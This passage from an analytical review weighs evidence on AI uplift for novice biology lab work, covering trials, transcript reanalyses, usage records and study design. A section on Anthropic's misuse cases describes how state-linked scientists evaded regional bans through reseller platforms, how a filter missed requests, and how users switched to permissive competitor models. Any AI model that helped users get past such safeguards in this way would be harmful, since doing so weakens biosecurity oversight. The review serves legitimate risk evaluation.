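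The results contain a little evidence on the second explanation. People who reported more experience with AI before the trial did not benefit more from access to models in cell culture, and may have benefited less, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Self-reported experience is also a weak measure of proficiency, since someone can use a chatbot every day to write emails and never learn how to ask it about a failed experiment.

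A reasoning test made up of visual puzzles was a better predictor. Each additional standard deviation in score was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, slightly more than the odds ratio of 1.8 for access to models. The association was about equally strong among participants with and without AI access.

The researchers could not tell how much each explanation contributed. Both may be true, and both involve poor questions from users, but they lead to different forecasts. If the written tests are the problem, a developer should discount high scores when estimating the risk from novices. If the problem is the participants' lack of skill with AI, the risk will rise as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same.

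Mistakes by the models play little part in either explanation, but Rodriguez and colleagues later read the participants' conversations and concluded that wrong advice accounted for part of the failure in cloning. A trial could show which explanation matters most by giving some novices much more training in using AI and having experts put the same tasks to the models.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In an earlier and much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein related to insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and each participant could make two attempts.

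On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. All five people with the model and four of those without it got through the first day. On the second day, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the remaining four without it. Everyone who reached the third day finished.

After two attempts, four people in the model group had succeeded. The control group's total is unclear, because the study describes one additional success, which would make two, but reports a total of three. The risk ratio therefore falls from 3 after one attempt to either 2 or 1.3 after two. Even the first-attempt difference, three successes versus one, could easily be due to chance. If the model had no effect and four of the ten people were going to succeed on the first attempt anyway, random assignment would put at least three of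 them in the model group about 26% of the time.

The help participants received also makes the result hard to interpret. When people in either arm got stuck, an expert helped them continue, for instance by suggesting another question to ask, so someone who would have failed alone could succeed. This probably helped the control arm more, since its members had no model to consult, which would have hidden some of the model's benefit. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and also think the task was too easy to separate the groups well.

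In the pilot's early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem went away when the researchers switched to o1 and its research mode. A written test can easily miss this kind of error, because the right answer depends on which machine is in the room.

Based on this experience, the researchers argue that laboratory studies of AI should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. That is sensible advice for a study with ten participants, but description alone cannot show whether people would have done as well without the model. The larger trial shows that a randomized comparison of more than 150 people is possible, although that number was still too small for the hardest outcome.

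### The UK institute's studies

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports two findings from the institute's own studies with people. In the first, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a virology procedure. Those with leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

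How much more likely participants with models were to succeed depends on the control group's success rate. If 10% of the control group wrote a feasible protocol, the odds ratio implies that about 34% of those with models did, or 3.4 times the control group's rate. If 40% of the control group succeeded, about 76% of those with models would have, or 1.9 times the rate. The institute does not give the rates, the number of participants or the models they used. The effect is large even at the lower end of the interval, and it is unlikely to be due to chance.

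The second finding is closer to the question of what novices can do in practice. In internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked a model, so the finding doesn't show how much of the success was due to AI. In the Massachusetts trial, five people completed the core sequence without a model.

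The link between heavier use and success also has more than one possible explanation. Asking more questions may have helped people succeed, but people who get further with an experiment also have more to ask about, and motivated people may both ask more questions and work more carefully. In the Massachusetts trial, heavier use did not clearly predict success at cell culture, although that estimate was also imprecise.

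### Do the findings conflict?

At first sight, the studies disagree about whether AI helps novices. Their designs account for much of the difference.

| | Massachusetts trial | Los Alamos pilot | UK protocol study | UK laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 staff with no biology laboratory experience | Non-experts, number not given | Novices, number not given |
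| Outcome | Three core laboratory tasks | One laboratory task | A feasible written protocol | Hard laboratory tasks |
| Human help | None with the science | Experts helped anyone who was stuck | Not given | Not given |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | About three days per attempt | Not given | Not given |
| Result with models | 0.79 times the success rate | 3 times the success rate at first, less after a second attempt | 4.7 times the odds | Some succeeded, no comparison given |

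The most important difference is the outcome measured. Suppose that 10% of novices can write a feasible protocol without a model and 34% can with one, and that one in five people with a feasible protocol manages to carry it out. Then 2% succeed in the laboratory without a model and about 7% with one. A trial the size of the Massachusetts one would have one or two successes in the control arm and about five in the model arm, too small a difference to be statistically significant. A large gain in planning and a null result in the laboratory can therefore both be correct.

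This example assumes that everyone has one chance to find a good plan. Over eight weeks, people without a model can keep searching, watching videos and learning from failed attempts, so the early advantage of having a model may shrink. The results for micropipetting and the Los Alamos pilot both fit this pattern, with a clearer lead at the start than at the end. A short study is therefore likely to find a larger ratio than a long one, even with the same users and model. Speed also matters for risk, because a person who needs less time needs less money and has fewer chances to be caught.

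The users' backgrounds probably matter too. The UK institute describes its protocol result as a benefit for people without a scientific background, while most participants in Massachusetts studied science and had some idea of how to look up a method. As in the planning trials, a model has more to add for people who know less, but they find it harder to use well, so it is hard to predict which group would gain more in a laboratory.

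*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the Massachusetts trial with the on-screen trial by Zhang and colleagues and infers that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The direction of this difference is plausible, since the risk ratio was about 3.4 in the on-screen trial and 1.42 in the pooled laboratory estimate. But the two studies also differed in participants, time limits and tasks, so hands-on work may explain only part of the gap.

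The only real disagreement is about how far to generalise. The UK institute presents its laboratory finding as evidence that models that score well on troubleshooting questions also give meaningful help in practice. The Massachusetts results support only a modest version of that claim for the models of mid-2025, which probably helped novices work faster and do better on individual tasks but were not shown to help them complete the whole sequence. The institute could justify a stronger claim if it published success rates for a control arm.

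### Newer models

These laboratory trials all used models released by late 2025, and there are no results yet from a comparable trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial with a 2026 model, but the novices only wrote plans. The co-author writing for METR proposed running a large trial every six months. At that pace, two more would have been due since the Massachusetts trial ended in August 2025.

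A new trial could well show more uplift, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants during cloning. Cloning was the only task on which people with models did worse than the control arm, and only 12 of the 77 completed it. Better advice on cloning could therefore raise the number who finish the core sequence, even if models helped no more with the other tasks.

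Robots may also do some of the manual work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which AI agents write a protocol, turn it into instructions for a two-armed robot and check for errors. It has cultured cells with results comparable to those of manual work. Few novices would have such equipment, but for those who did, a trial of manual skill would underestimate what they could achieve.

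## What the chat transcripts show about why novices failed

The completion figures from the Massachusetts trial show how many people finished each task but not what stopped the others. The organisers also kept the participants' conversations with the models, search histories and laboratory notebooks. These records sometimes show whether a person asked a poor question, got a wrong answer or made a mistake at the bench.

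### How people used the models

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. The average participant attended 37 sessions, which comes to roughly 850 prompts each. Hong and colleagues measured individual use in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and the totals ranged from almost none to 1.4 million, or perhaps a million words. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture or an unfamiliar instrument could have spared them a long description. The true share may be lower, because the records from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens, left out uploaded files.

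Hong and colleagues tested whether people who used the models more did better, but only for cell culture, since too few people completed the harder tasks. Each additional standard deviation in tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploaded images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). They conclude that heavier users did not perform better.

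The estimates are too imprecise to show whether heavier use of the models helped. The group with model access had a 69% success rate at cell culture. Given the interval for tokens, the success rate for participants who used one standard deviation more could be anywhere from 61% to 86%. The benefit of heavier use could be as large as the estimated benefit of having the models at all.

Even a precise finding of no link with token counts would not show that skill with models is irrelevant, because token counts measure only how much someone used a model. A user who pastes in a long DNA sequence and asks the model to identify it uses far more tokens than one who asks a short, exact question about the same sequence.

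People who are struggling may also ask the model more questions, which can make heavy use look harmful even if it helps everyone. Suppose that with light use of a model, half the participants succeed 80% of the time and the other half, who struggle with the task, succeed 50% of the time. Heavy use raises everyone's success rate by 10 percentage points. If 80% of the strugglers are heavy users but only 20% of the others are, heavy users succeed 66% of the time overall and light users 74%.

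Heavy use of a model can be a sign that the user is struggling. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of general language model use, participants reported that 30.0% of their conversations with follow-up prompts had failed, compared with 12.0% of those with a single prompt. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 prompts and successful ones 3.12. The tasks were not laboratory work, and in a laboratory, struggling can also reduce use, because people who get discouraged stop asking. Total use is therefore a poor measure of user proficiency, and researchers have to read the questions users asked.

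Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to believe that the models were helping them less, while the control arm came to believe that models would have helped them more. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. The control arm could not use the models, so its growing faith in them is not evidence that they would have helped.

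YouTube's lead over each individual model in the exit surveys may reflect how much easier it is to learn sterile technique from a demonstration, as Hong and colleagues suggest. But participants could divide their praise among three companies' models, while YouTube had no close rival, which put the models at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. In the control arm, each additional standard deviation of YouTube searching was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success at cell culture, compared with 1.08 times in the arm with models. Videos may have mattered less to people who could ask a model, but the difference between the arms could easily be due to chance.

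### One decision in the cloning task

The chats are more informative about molecular cloning, the one task on which people with models did worse than the control arm. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get accurate help with cloning, which required a model to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials. The models often got both wrong. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

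Finding such errors systematically takes a lot of work. The trial co-author who wrote for METR lists it among the unsolved problems of running these studies, because the wrong advice is scattered through hundreds of pages. At 850 prompts per person, the whole group would have written about 65,000 prompts.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND made the problem manageable by concentrating on one decision. Each participant had to work out which fragments from a bank of 17 DNA fragments would join to make each of two target molecules, and which method to use. The team chose this step because cloning couldn't succeed unless it was done correctly, they expected the models to answer correctly if given enough context, and the notebooks recorded what people had used. Participants also made the choice entirely on a computer, so poor manual technique cannot explain a mistake.

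Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original study coded 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people made both molecules. On those figures, nearly everyone who ordered materials knew what to use, but most then failed in the lab.

But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt before they gave up or the trial ended. They found that 27 people, including the four whom the original study had coded as wrong, had used the wrong combination of fragments. Another four had the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose design could have worked.

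| Where people with models stopped | Original coding | Coding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong fragments | 4 | 27 |
| Right fragments, wrong method | not coded | 4 |
| Apparently right design, but failed to make both molecules | 44 | 17 |
| Made both molecules | 12 | 12 |

Both columns show 12 successes, but the number of people who had a fair chance at the hands-on work falls from 56 to 29, so the apparent success rate at the bench rises from 21% to 41%.

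Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation actually measured and what claims that supports. The original coding measured what people ordered, which was a poor guide to what they put in the tube. This also makes the group's lead on the intermediate steps of cloning, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* emphasises, less convincing, because one of those steps was requesting the correct materials, and a person could get credit for it by ordering extra materials.

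Rodriguez and colleagues blame part of the failure on frequent wrong advice from the models. The count of 27 alone doesn't show how often the model was at fault, because some users may have left out the sequences or ignored a correct answer. The counts also cover only people with models, so they don't show whether people in the control arm, where 14 of 76 succeeded, chose fragments any better.

### Why 41% is an upper estimate

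People who used the wrong fragments could not show whether they were able to do the hands-on work correctly. Computer simulations have the same limitation. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of cloning plans, uses a simulator that reports the first error that blocks a plan, so its results don't show whether the later steps would have worked.

If all 31 people with a faulty design would have failed at the bench anyway, the hands-on success rate among the 60 who requested materials would be 12 of 60, or 20%. If they were as good at the bench as the other 29, it would be 41%. The true rate is probably in between, because the people who chose correctly were likely more careful or more able in general, and so better at the bench.

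Using only the last attempt may also push the figure up. Someone might start with the right fragments, ruin the experiment through poor technique, blame the design and switch to the wrong fragments. The notebook coding would count that person among the 27, and the calculation would omit the failure of technique.

However, the 41% figure may understate how well people would do if they had the right design from the start, because a person who found it in the seventh week had few sessions left to practise. The sample is also small, with 12 successes among 29 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59% before accounting for any of these complications.

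The definition of success was also strict, requiring two molecules with no unapproved differences from the target sequences. More people, 22 in all, made at least one acceptable molecule. If all 22 were among the 29 with a sound design, about three-quarters of those 29 could do the bench work well enough to make one. But some of the 22 may have been outside that group, because a person could have chosen correctly for one molecule and wrongly for the other.

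These figures give a rough estimate of how much good advice might have helped. If all 60 people had used the right design and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have made both molecules. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the control arm, a risk ratio of about 1.75. If the 31 people with faulty designs were only half as likely as the others to succeed at the lab work, the total would be about 18 and the ratio about 1.3. Correct advice on this one decision could therefore have moved the group from slightly behind the control arm to ahead of it, though probably not by a dramatic margin.

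Only 14 people with models produced the virus, so better cloning could have raised the number who completed the core sequence, the trial's main outcome, from four to at most 14, unless it also freed time for the other tasks. The result would have been statistically significant only if nearly all 14 had succeeded at cloning.

### Asking newer models the same questions

The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined avoided several mistakes that the mid-2025 models had made. In their illustrated example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

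The newer models also handled low-quality prompts much better. This may matter more than the corrected mistakes, because some of the gap attributed to user proficiency in a trial could close with the next model release.

Researchers often make this kind of comparison by replaying recorded prompts. They take a question that a participant typed in 2025, send it to a newer model and grade the answer. The method is inexpensive, and the questions come from real novices, including their wrong names and missing details. Because the wording stays the same, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the models or their settings.

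Replaying a transcript with a new model cannot reproduce the conversation the user would have had with it, because the user's later questions depended on the old model's answers. For example, if a model recommends the wrong fragments, the user might order them, see the experiment fail and return to ask why. Had the first answer been correct, the user would have asked about something else. A tester can replay only the opening prompt, which leaves out most of the conversation, or include the old model's replies, which gives the new model bad advice that it may correct or accept.

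Replay can make a newer model look worse than it is. *BenchBench-Cloning* scores a single reply to a fixed request, but acknowledges that scientists often let the model ask what materials they have and revise the plan after feedback. If a novice asks a vague question about cloning, a good response may be to ask for the DNA sequences. In a replay nobody supplies them, so the grader may record a failure.

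Replay also favours the newer model because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A model that answers each question correctly half the time will correct about half of its own recorded mistakes when asked again. If researchers collect an old model's errors and test an equally good new model on the same questions, accuracy could appear to rise from 0% to 50%. Rerunning the old model on those questions too removes this false improvement.

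Failed conversations also supply a disproportionate share of the recorded prompts. The figures in *MonitrLLM* imply that about 23% of conversations failed and that these supplied about 37% of the prompts. A score that counts every prompt equally therefore gives failed conversations extra weight, which exaggerates the old model's weakness and the room for improvement.

A replay also ends with the model's answer. It can show that a 2026 model would have named the right fragments, but not whether the participant would have trusted the answer, ordered those fragments and carried out the experiment correctly. The comparison therefore supports the prediction that newer models would help more with cloning, but it doesn't show how much more often people would succeed.

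### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

People who took the trial's null result as proof that a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back could also cite Romero-Severson and colleagues, who had considered lack of skill a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge. If it is, better answers from a model will not help novices much.

SecureBio criticised this position in October 2026, a week before the reanalysis appeared. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they place several skills of intermediate difficulty between the manual techniques a beginner can learn in days or weeks and diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. Learning to run a procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common problems such as contamination. Learning to adapt a procedure to different equipment or conditions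 takes months to years.

Their argument also depends on the claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. A sceptic could accept all their learning times and still reject that claim. Trials with harmless tasks can't settle it, because they measure how fast people learn particular skills, not which skills building a weapon would require.

Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are within reach, citing the estimated 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM (an international competition in engineering biology), and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that many people can learn laboratory work. They are weak evidence of how often someone succeeds alone, because most students have teachers and because hobbyists who fail at home seldom write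 about it.

The Massachusetts trial is a better test of that, because nobody taught the participants any laboratory technique. The control arm's success at cell culture supports SecureBio, but its 12% success rate at virus production supports the sceptics.

In the original coding of the cloning task, 44 people with access to models seemed to have had the right design and failed at the bench. A recount based on the notebooks reduces that to 17, fewer than the 31 who used the wrong fragments or method. Anyone who cited the cloning result as proof of a hands-on barrier was therefore relying on a figure more than twice the corrected one. Those 31 people lacked a correct answer to a question about DNA sequences, which an expert could have written down and a better model can supply.

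Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately studied a decision that involves no manual skill, so their count is weak evidence about what went wrong in cell culture or virus production. It is also not independent of SecureBio's argument, because Nelly Mak co-wrote both. But the count relies on what participants wrote down at the time, so it is harder to skew towards a preferred conclusion than a general reading of the chats.

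Chat transcripts are also much better at revealing bad advice than bad technique. A participant who contaminates a sample without noticing won't mention it, and the model can't see it happen. Even an ordinary failure may not appear in the transcript. *MonitrLLM* describes a conversation that looked productive and that the user rated well, and only a separate note on the outcome revealed that it had failed.

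The transcripts and notebooks are therefore good evidence that lack of skill was not the only obstacle, and that in cloning it was a smaller obstacle than the completion figures suggested. It may still have been a large one, since 17 of the 29 people who had a workable design failed to make both molecules in a trial that allowed unlimited attempts. Some may have run out of time and others may have repeated the same mistake, but someone would have had to watch them work to tell which.

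## Records of how people use AI for biology outside experiments

In these trials, researchers recruited the participants and chose their tasks. AI companies also have messages from people asking their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of this data. Researchers outside these companies can read the companies' own analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, or use public collections of chats, which skew towards casual use.

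### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists who had got around Anthropic's ban on service in certain countries. Four of the five projects had state support or a link to a state institution. Anthropic did not name the people, institutions or countries, and does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

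The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application in virology. Anthropic investigated because the applicants, who seemed to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about study design, data analysis and writing. In the third, one customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The researchers in the second and third cases used Claude for computational projects with mainly medical aims, and one of them told it to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

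Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform, and notified governments and other affected AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days. The company treats the cases as evidence that scientists doing risky research for states of concern want American models and will hide their identities to get them, but not as evidence of an imminent threat.

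Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says it finds misuse through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. As far as the published accounts show, the biology filter prompted only the first investigation. That may have involved luck, because the blocked request would normally have gone through the platform, which hid the content of its users' messages. The filter, which Anthropic had designed to keep novices away from information about known weapons, let the third user's grant application through and hardly interfered with the last two projects. Anthropic banned the last two researchers for breaking its regional restrictions, so it might never have noticed a scientist doing the same work from a permitted country.

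In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, calls them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. His description goes well beyond Anthropic's own claim. The published details show that the research could serve a weapons programme, but not that it did, and outsiders can't check further without the names. The headline also overstates the blocking, since in three of the five cases Claude did much of what the users wanted before the bans.

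The cases provide little evidence about uplift. Anthropic estimates that the second researcher gained only limited, mostly clerical help, partly because the models involved could not do expert-level biology. That reasoning uses the models' abilities to infer how much the researcher gained, an inference that trials with a control arm are designed to test. A scientist who already has training and a laboratory might gain a lot from fast clerical help. AI clearly saved time on the grant application written in an hour, but nobody knows how good the applicant's own version would have been.

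### How scientists use AI day to day

The broadest study of ordinary use is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. It combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of scientists. Automated classifiers removed educational and non-work conversations, kept those linked to occupations in which research is common, and then picked out the scientific work, so the number of scientific conversations is smaller than 15 million. The filtering also discarded most students and hobbyists, who are the closest match in the data to the novices in trials.

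*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and the average respondent reported saving almost seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Hall also notes that the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

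About 44% of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The bottleneck can move to experiments even if AI speeds them up too. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of desk work and ten weeks of experiments. If AI halves the desk work and shortens the experiments by a tenth, experiments go from 50% to 64% of the total time.

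A second study, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), counted what people did with Claude in about 207,000 research sessions on the company's consumer plans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Activity | Estimated share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
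| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Gathering data takes slightly more of researchers' time than analysing it but accounts for only about a third as many Claude sessions. Anthropic attributes this to the physical work that data gathering often involves. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks rated lowest for AI capability, which includes most physical tasks. A language model rated the tasks by what AI could do in theory, so the match between use and capability depends on how accurate those ratings are. Session counts are also a crude measure, since one session may save a minute and another a week.

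Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages in OpenAI's records from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including biology. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. In an earlier OpenAI report, covered in Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), analysis and calculation had the smallest share of use, whereas analysis ranked first in Anthropic's study. The companies have different products and sort messages into different categories, so neither ranking reliably shows what scientists in general do with AI.

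The figures also depend on whether a study counts people or sessions. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* summary page reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, while ideas account for 4.2% of sessions in Anthropic's table. Both could be true of the same group if most of them ask for ideas only occasionally. Anthropic also suggests that some idea generation happens in sessions that its classifier labels as something else.

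The *2026 Biotech AI Report* (2026), a survey of biologists in industry by the software vendor Benchling, found that 76% of respondents were adopting AI tools for searching literature and 71% were adopting models of protein structure and properties. Every respondent's organisation already used AI, so the results can be used to compare uses but not to estimate how common AI is in biotechnology.

### Why scientists use AI less at the bench

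Light use of AI in the laboratory does not necessarily mean that the AI has low capability. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research, in their workplaces where possible, and found three barriers to using AI. Some experiments were too valuable to risk an AI error. AI was also hard to use in some workplaces, such as a sterile bench crowded with delicate equipment. Finally, the scientists felt that AI could not match human tacit knowledge, such as how to handle a fragile part by feel.

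The first barrier depends on the consequences of a mistake, so a person with less to lose might ignore it. A hands-free device might remove the second without any change in the model. Only the third is mainly about what a model can do, and the evidence for it is the scientists' impressions. The interviews covered 12 people in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour, so they can't show how common each barrier is among biologists.

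Scientists may also avoid AI for reasons unrelated to the task. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) analysed a June 2024 survey of staff at two large German research organisations. The most common reasons for limited use were legal uncertainty, lack of knowledge and worries about data protection. Someone planning a crime would be unlikely to share the concern about legal uncertainty, but might worry a lot about data protection.

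### How safeguards change the record

Safeguards complicate both trials and records of real use by removing some of a model's help. In the second of Anthropic's cases, filters on the stronger models confined the researcher's sensitive work to the company's weakest class of models. The messages therefore show an expert getting modest help, but not how much help the same expert could have got from a stronger model without filters.

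Safeguards can also lead people to use other companies' models. The platform in the first case began using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic then saw mainly the requests that the developers expected Claude to accept, and the more worrying part of the conversation took place on the competitor's system. When a filter blocks a request, the company sees the question but does not learn whether the user could have used the answer.

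None of the biology cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The models' stricter safeguards may have stopped or discouraged such users, restricted access to Mythos may have kept them from using it, or they may have used the models without the company noticing.

Trends in the number of cases are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people misuse a model in one year and the company finds 10% of them. The next year, 40 of them switch to other models because of stricter safeguards, and the company, with better detection, finds 30% of the 60 who stay. Reported cases rise from 10 to 18, even though fewer people are misusing the company's model and the same number are misusing AI overall.

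### What the records leave out

Nobody knows how many cases the companies miss, partly because users send so many messages about ordinary science. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports an average of 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users. If a filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those messages, it would raise 8,400 false alarms a week. If ten messages came from a real weapons project and the filter caught them all, only about one flag in 840 would be genuine. Investigators therefore need other clues, such as a false identity or a suspicious institution, and will tend to miss people who leave no such clues.

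Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search provides useful context for the five cases, but it covered only institutions already under suspicion. A company could estimate the total number of cases, including undetected ones, by comparing two independent methods of detection. If one found 20 cases and the other found 15, with 5 in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The true total would probably be higher, because people careful enough to escape one method are more likely to escape the other.

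Intent is even harder to determine. The same experiment may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a capable user would not announce a plan to cause harm. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. Even an honest user might therefore be wrong about the purpose of the project.

The messages usually end before the laboratory work does. Anthropic could infer that the research in its first case had gone beyond a funding proposal only because Claude later helped edit the results. Most users don't send later messages like these, so a company can't tell whether they followed the advice, ignored it or failed in the laboratory.

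Usage records have no control arm, so researchers often ask users what they would have done without AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that the 251 scientists surveyed by Liao and colleagues estimated that coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and developing ideas twice as long. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted in the article, doubts these figures because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity. All the participants had signed up for a free research plan, so many were probably enthusiasts.

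Finally, no company sees what people do with models they download and run on their own computers. One of the military software developers in Anthropic's report ran such a model alongside Claude, though that case did not involve biology. A company's records may therefore be incomplete even for the users it catches, and they omit people who use only downloaded models.

### What trials can take from the records

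The records are more useful as a source of realistic questions. *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (Ai2, 2026) introduced an open collection of 258,935 queries to Ai2's research assistant, from users who had agreed to share them. Queries to its question-answering tool averaged 37 words, compared with about 5 for an ordinary academic search. Some were detailed requests with more than 15 fields to fill in. Others were misspelled, or described a half-remembered paper and asked for its name. Testers could use the collection to make benchmark questions more like real queries, although it spans dozens of disciplines and its users are not novices as the trials define them.

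Researchers can also compare how trial participants check answers with how scientists do. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. If novices in a trial question a model less as the task gets harder, they may be accepting mistakes that a scientist would challenge. The rate came from automatic classification, which protected users' privacy but, as 许 reports, left no way for a person to check the labels. The rate also excludes any checking that scientists did outside the chat.

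The records suggest that users differ from the participants in most trials. All five of Anthropic's cases involved trained scientists, several with access to a laboratory, who wanted help with grant applications, analysis and study design. The trials with PhD-level biologists come closest to this group, but they mostly graded protocols and lasted a few hours or days, compared with weeks of messages in the records. This supports running longer trials with experts, but not dropping novices, because a novice who asks a crude question may be refused straight away and never do enough to become a published case.

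The way people use AI also changes between trials. Ai2 found that even queries to its traditional search engine grew from an average of 4.8 words in 2022 to more than 6 in 2025, and the share with at least one explicit constraint rose from 7% to 10%. People also used techniques from general chatbots in the research tools, such as telling the model to act as an expert. Novices who join a trial in 2027 may therefore be more practised than those who joined in 2025, even without training from the organisers. But query length, like token count, is a poor measure of proficiency, so researchers would have to grade a sample of questions from each year to find out whether users are improving.

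## How to design a study that separates the two

To find out whether the model or its users limited a result, researchers have to change one while keeping the other the same. Most trials so far varied only whether people had a model. Some additions that would separate the effects of the model and its users require few extra resources. The most informative addition, comparing trained and untrained users on different models, may need several times as many participants as any laboratory trial has had.

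### A model-alone arm

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people without AI, the model without people, and people with the model. Comparing these shows the uplift and the unused capability. The researchers also define a *synergy ratio*, which is the score of people using the model divided by the higher of the scores for people alone and the model alone.

Suppose people score 10% with the internet and 30% with a model, while the model scores 60% alone. The uplift ratio is 3 (30/10), but the synergy ratio is only 0.5 (30/60). Without a *model-alone arm*, in which the model does the same task with no human user, researchers would see the threefold gain but not that users scored only half as high as the model alone.

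Researchers should run this arm both with the exact instructions that participants get and with the best prompts and tools that testers can devise. If the model scores 60% with the participants' instructions, a lack of clever prompting cannot explain why users scored 30%, because anyone could have pasted in the task and copied out the answer. If it scores 60% only with expert prompting, better training or a better product might close the gap.

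Each participant should also use one model throughout the study. In the Massachusetts trial, participants could switch among models from three companies, and the last model added, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended. This reflects how people use AI in practice, but it leaves no single model-alone score to compare with the participants' results.

A language model can't do laboratory work by itself, but a trained technician can carry out its plan exactly as written. If the technician succeeds where novices using the same model fail, the model can produce a good enough plan, and the difference must come from the novices' questions, judgement or manual skill.

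The model-alone arm is also easy to repeat with each new model. Anthropic had two teams of its staff program a robot dog, one with Claude's help. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did every task the teams had completed, without human help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team. Users' skill with AI no longer limits the result on a task like that, and a trial that measured only people would not have shown the change.

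### Users with different skills

Researchers can't assign people's knowledge of biology, but they can recruit novices, biology graduates and specialists, then randomly choose who in each group gets the model. This gives a fair estimate of uplift for each group. Comparisons between groups are less reliable, because specialists may also differ from novices in age, motivation and experience with AI.

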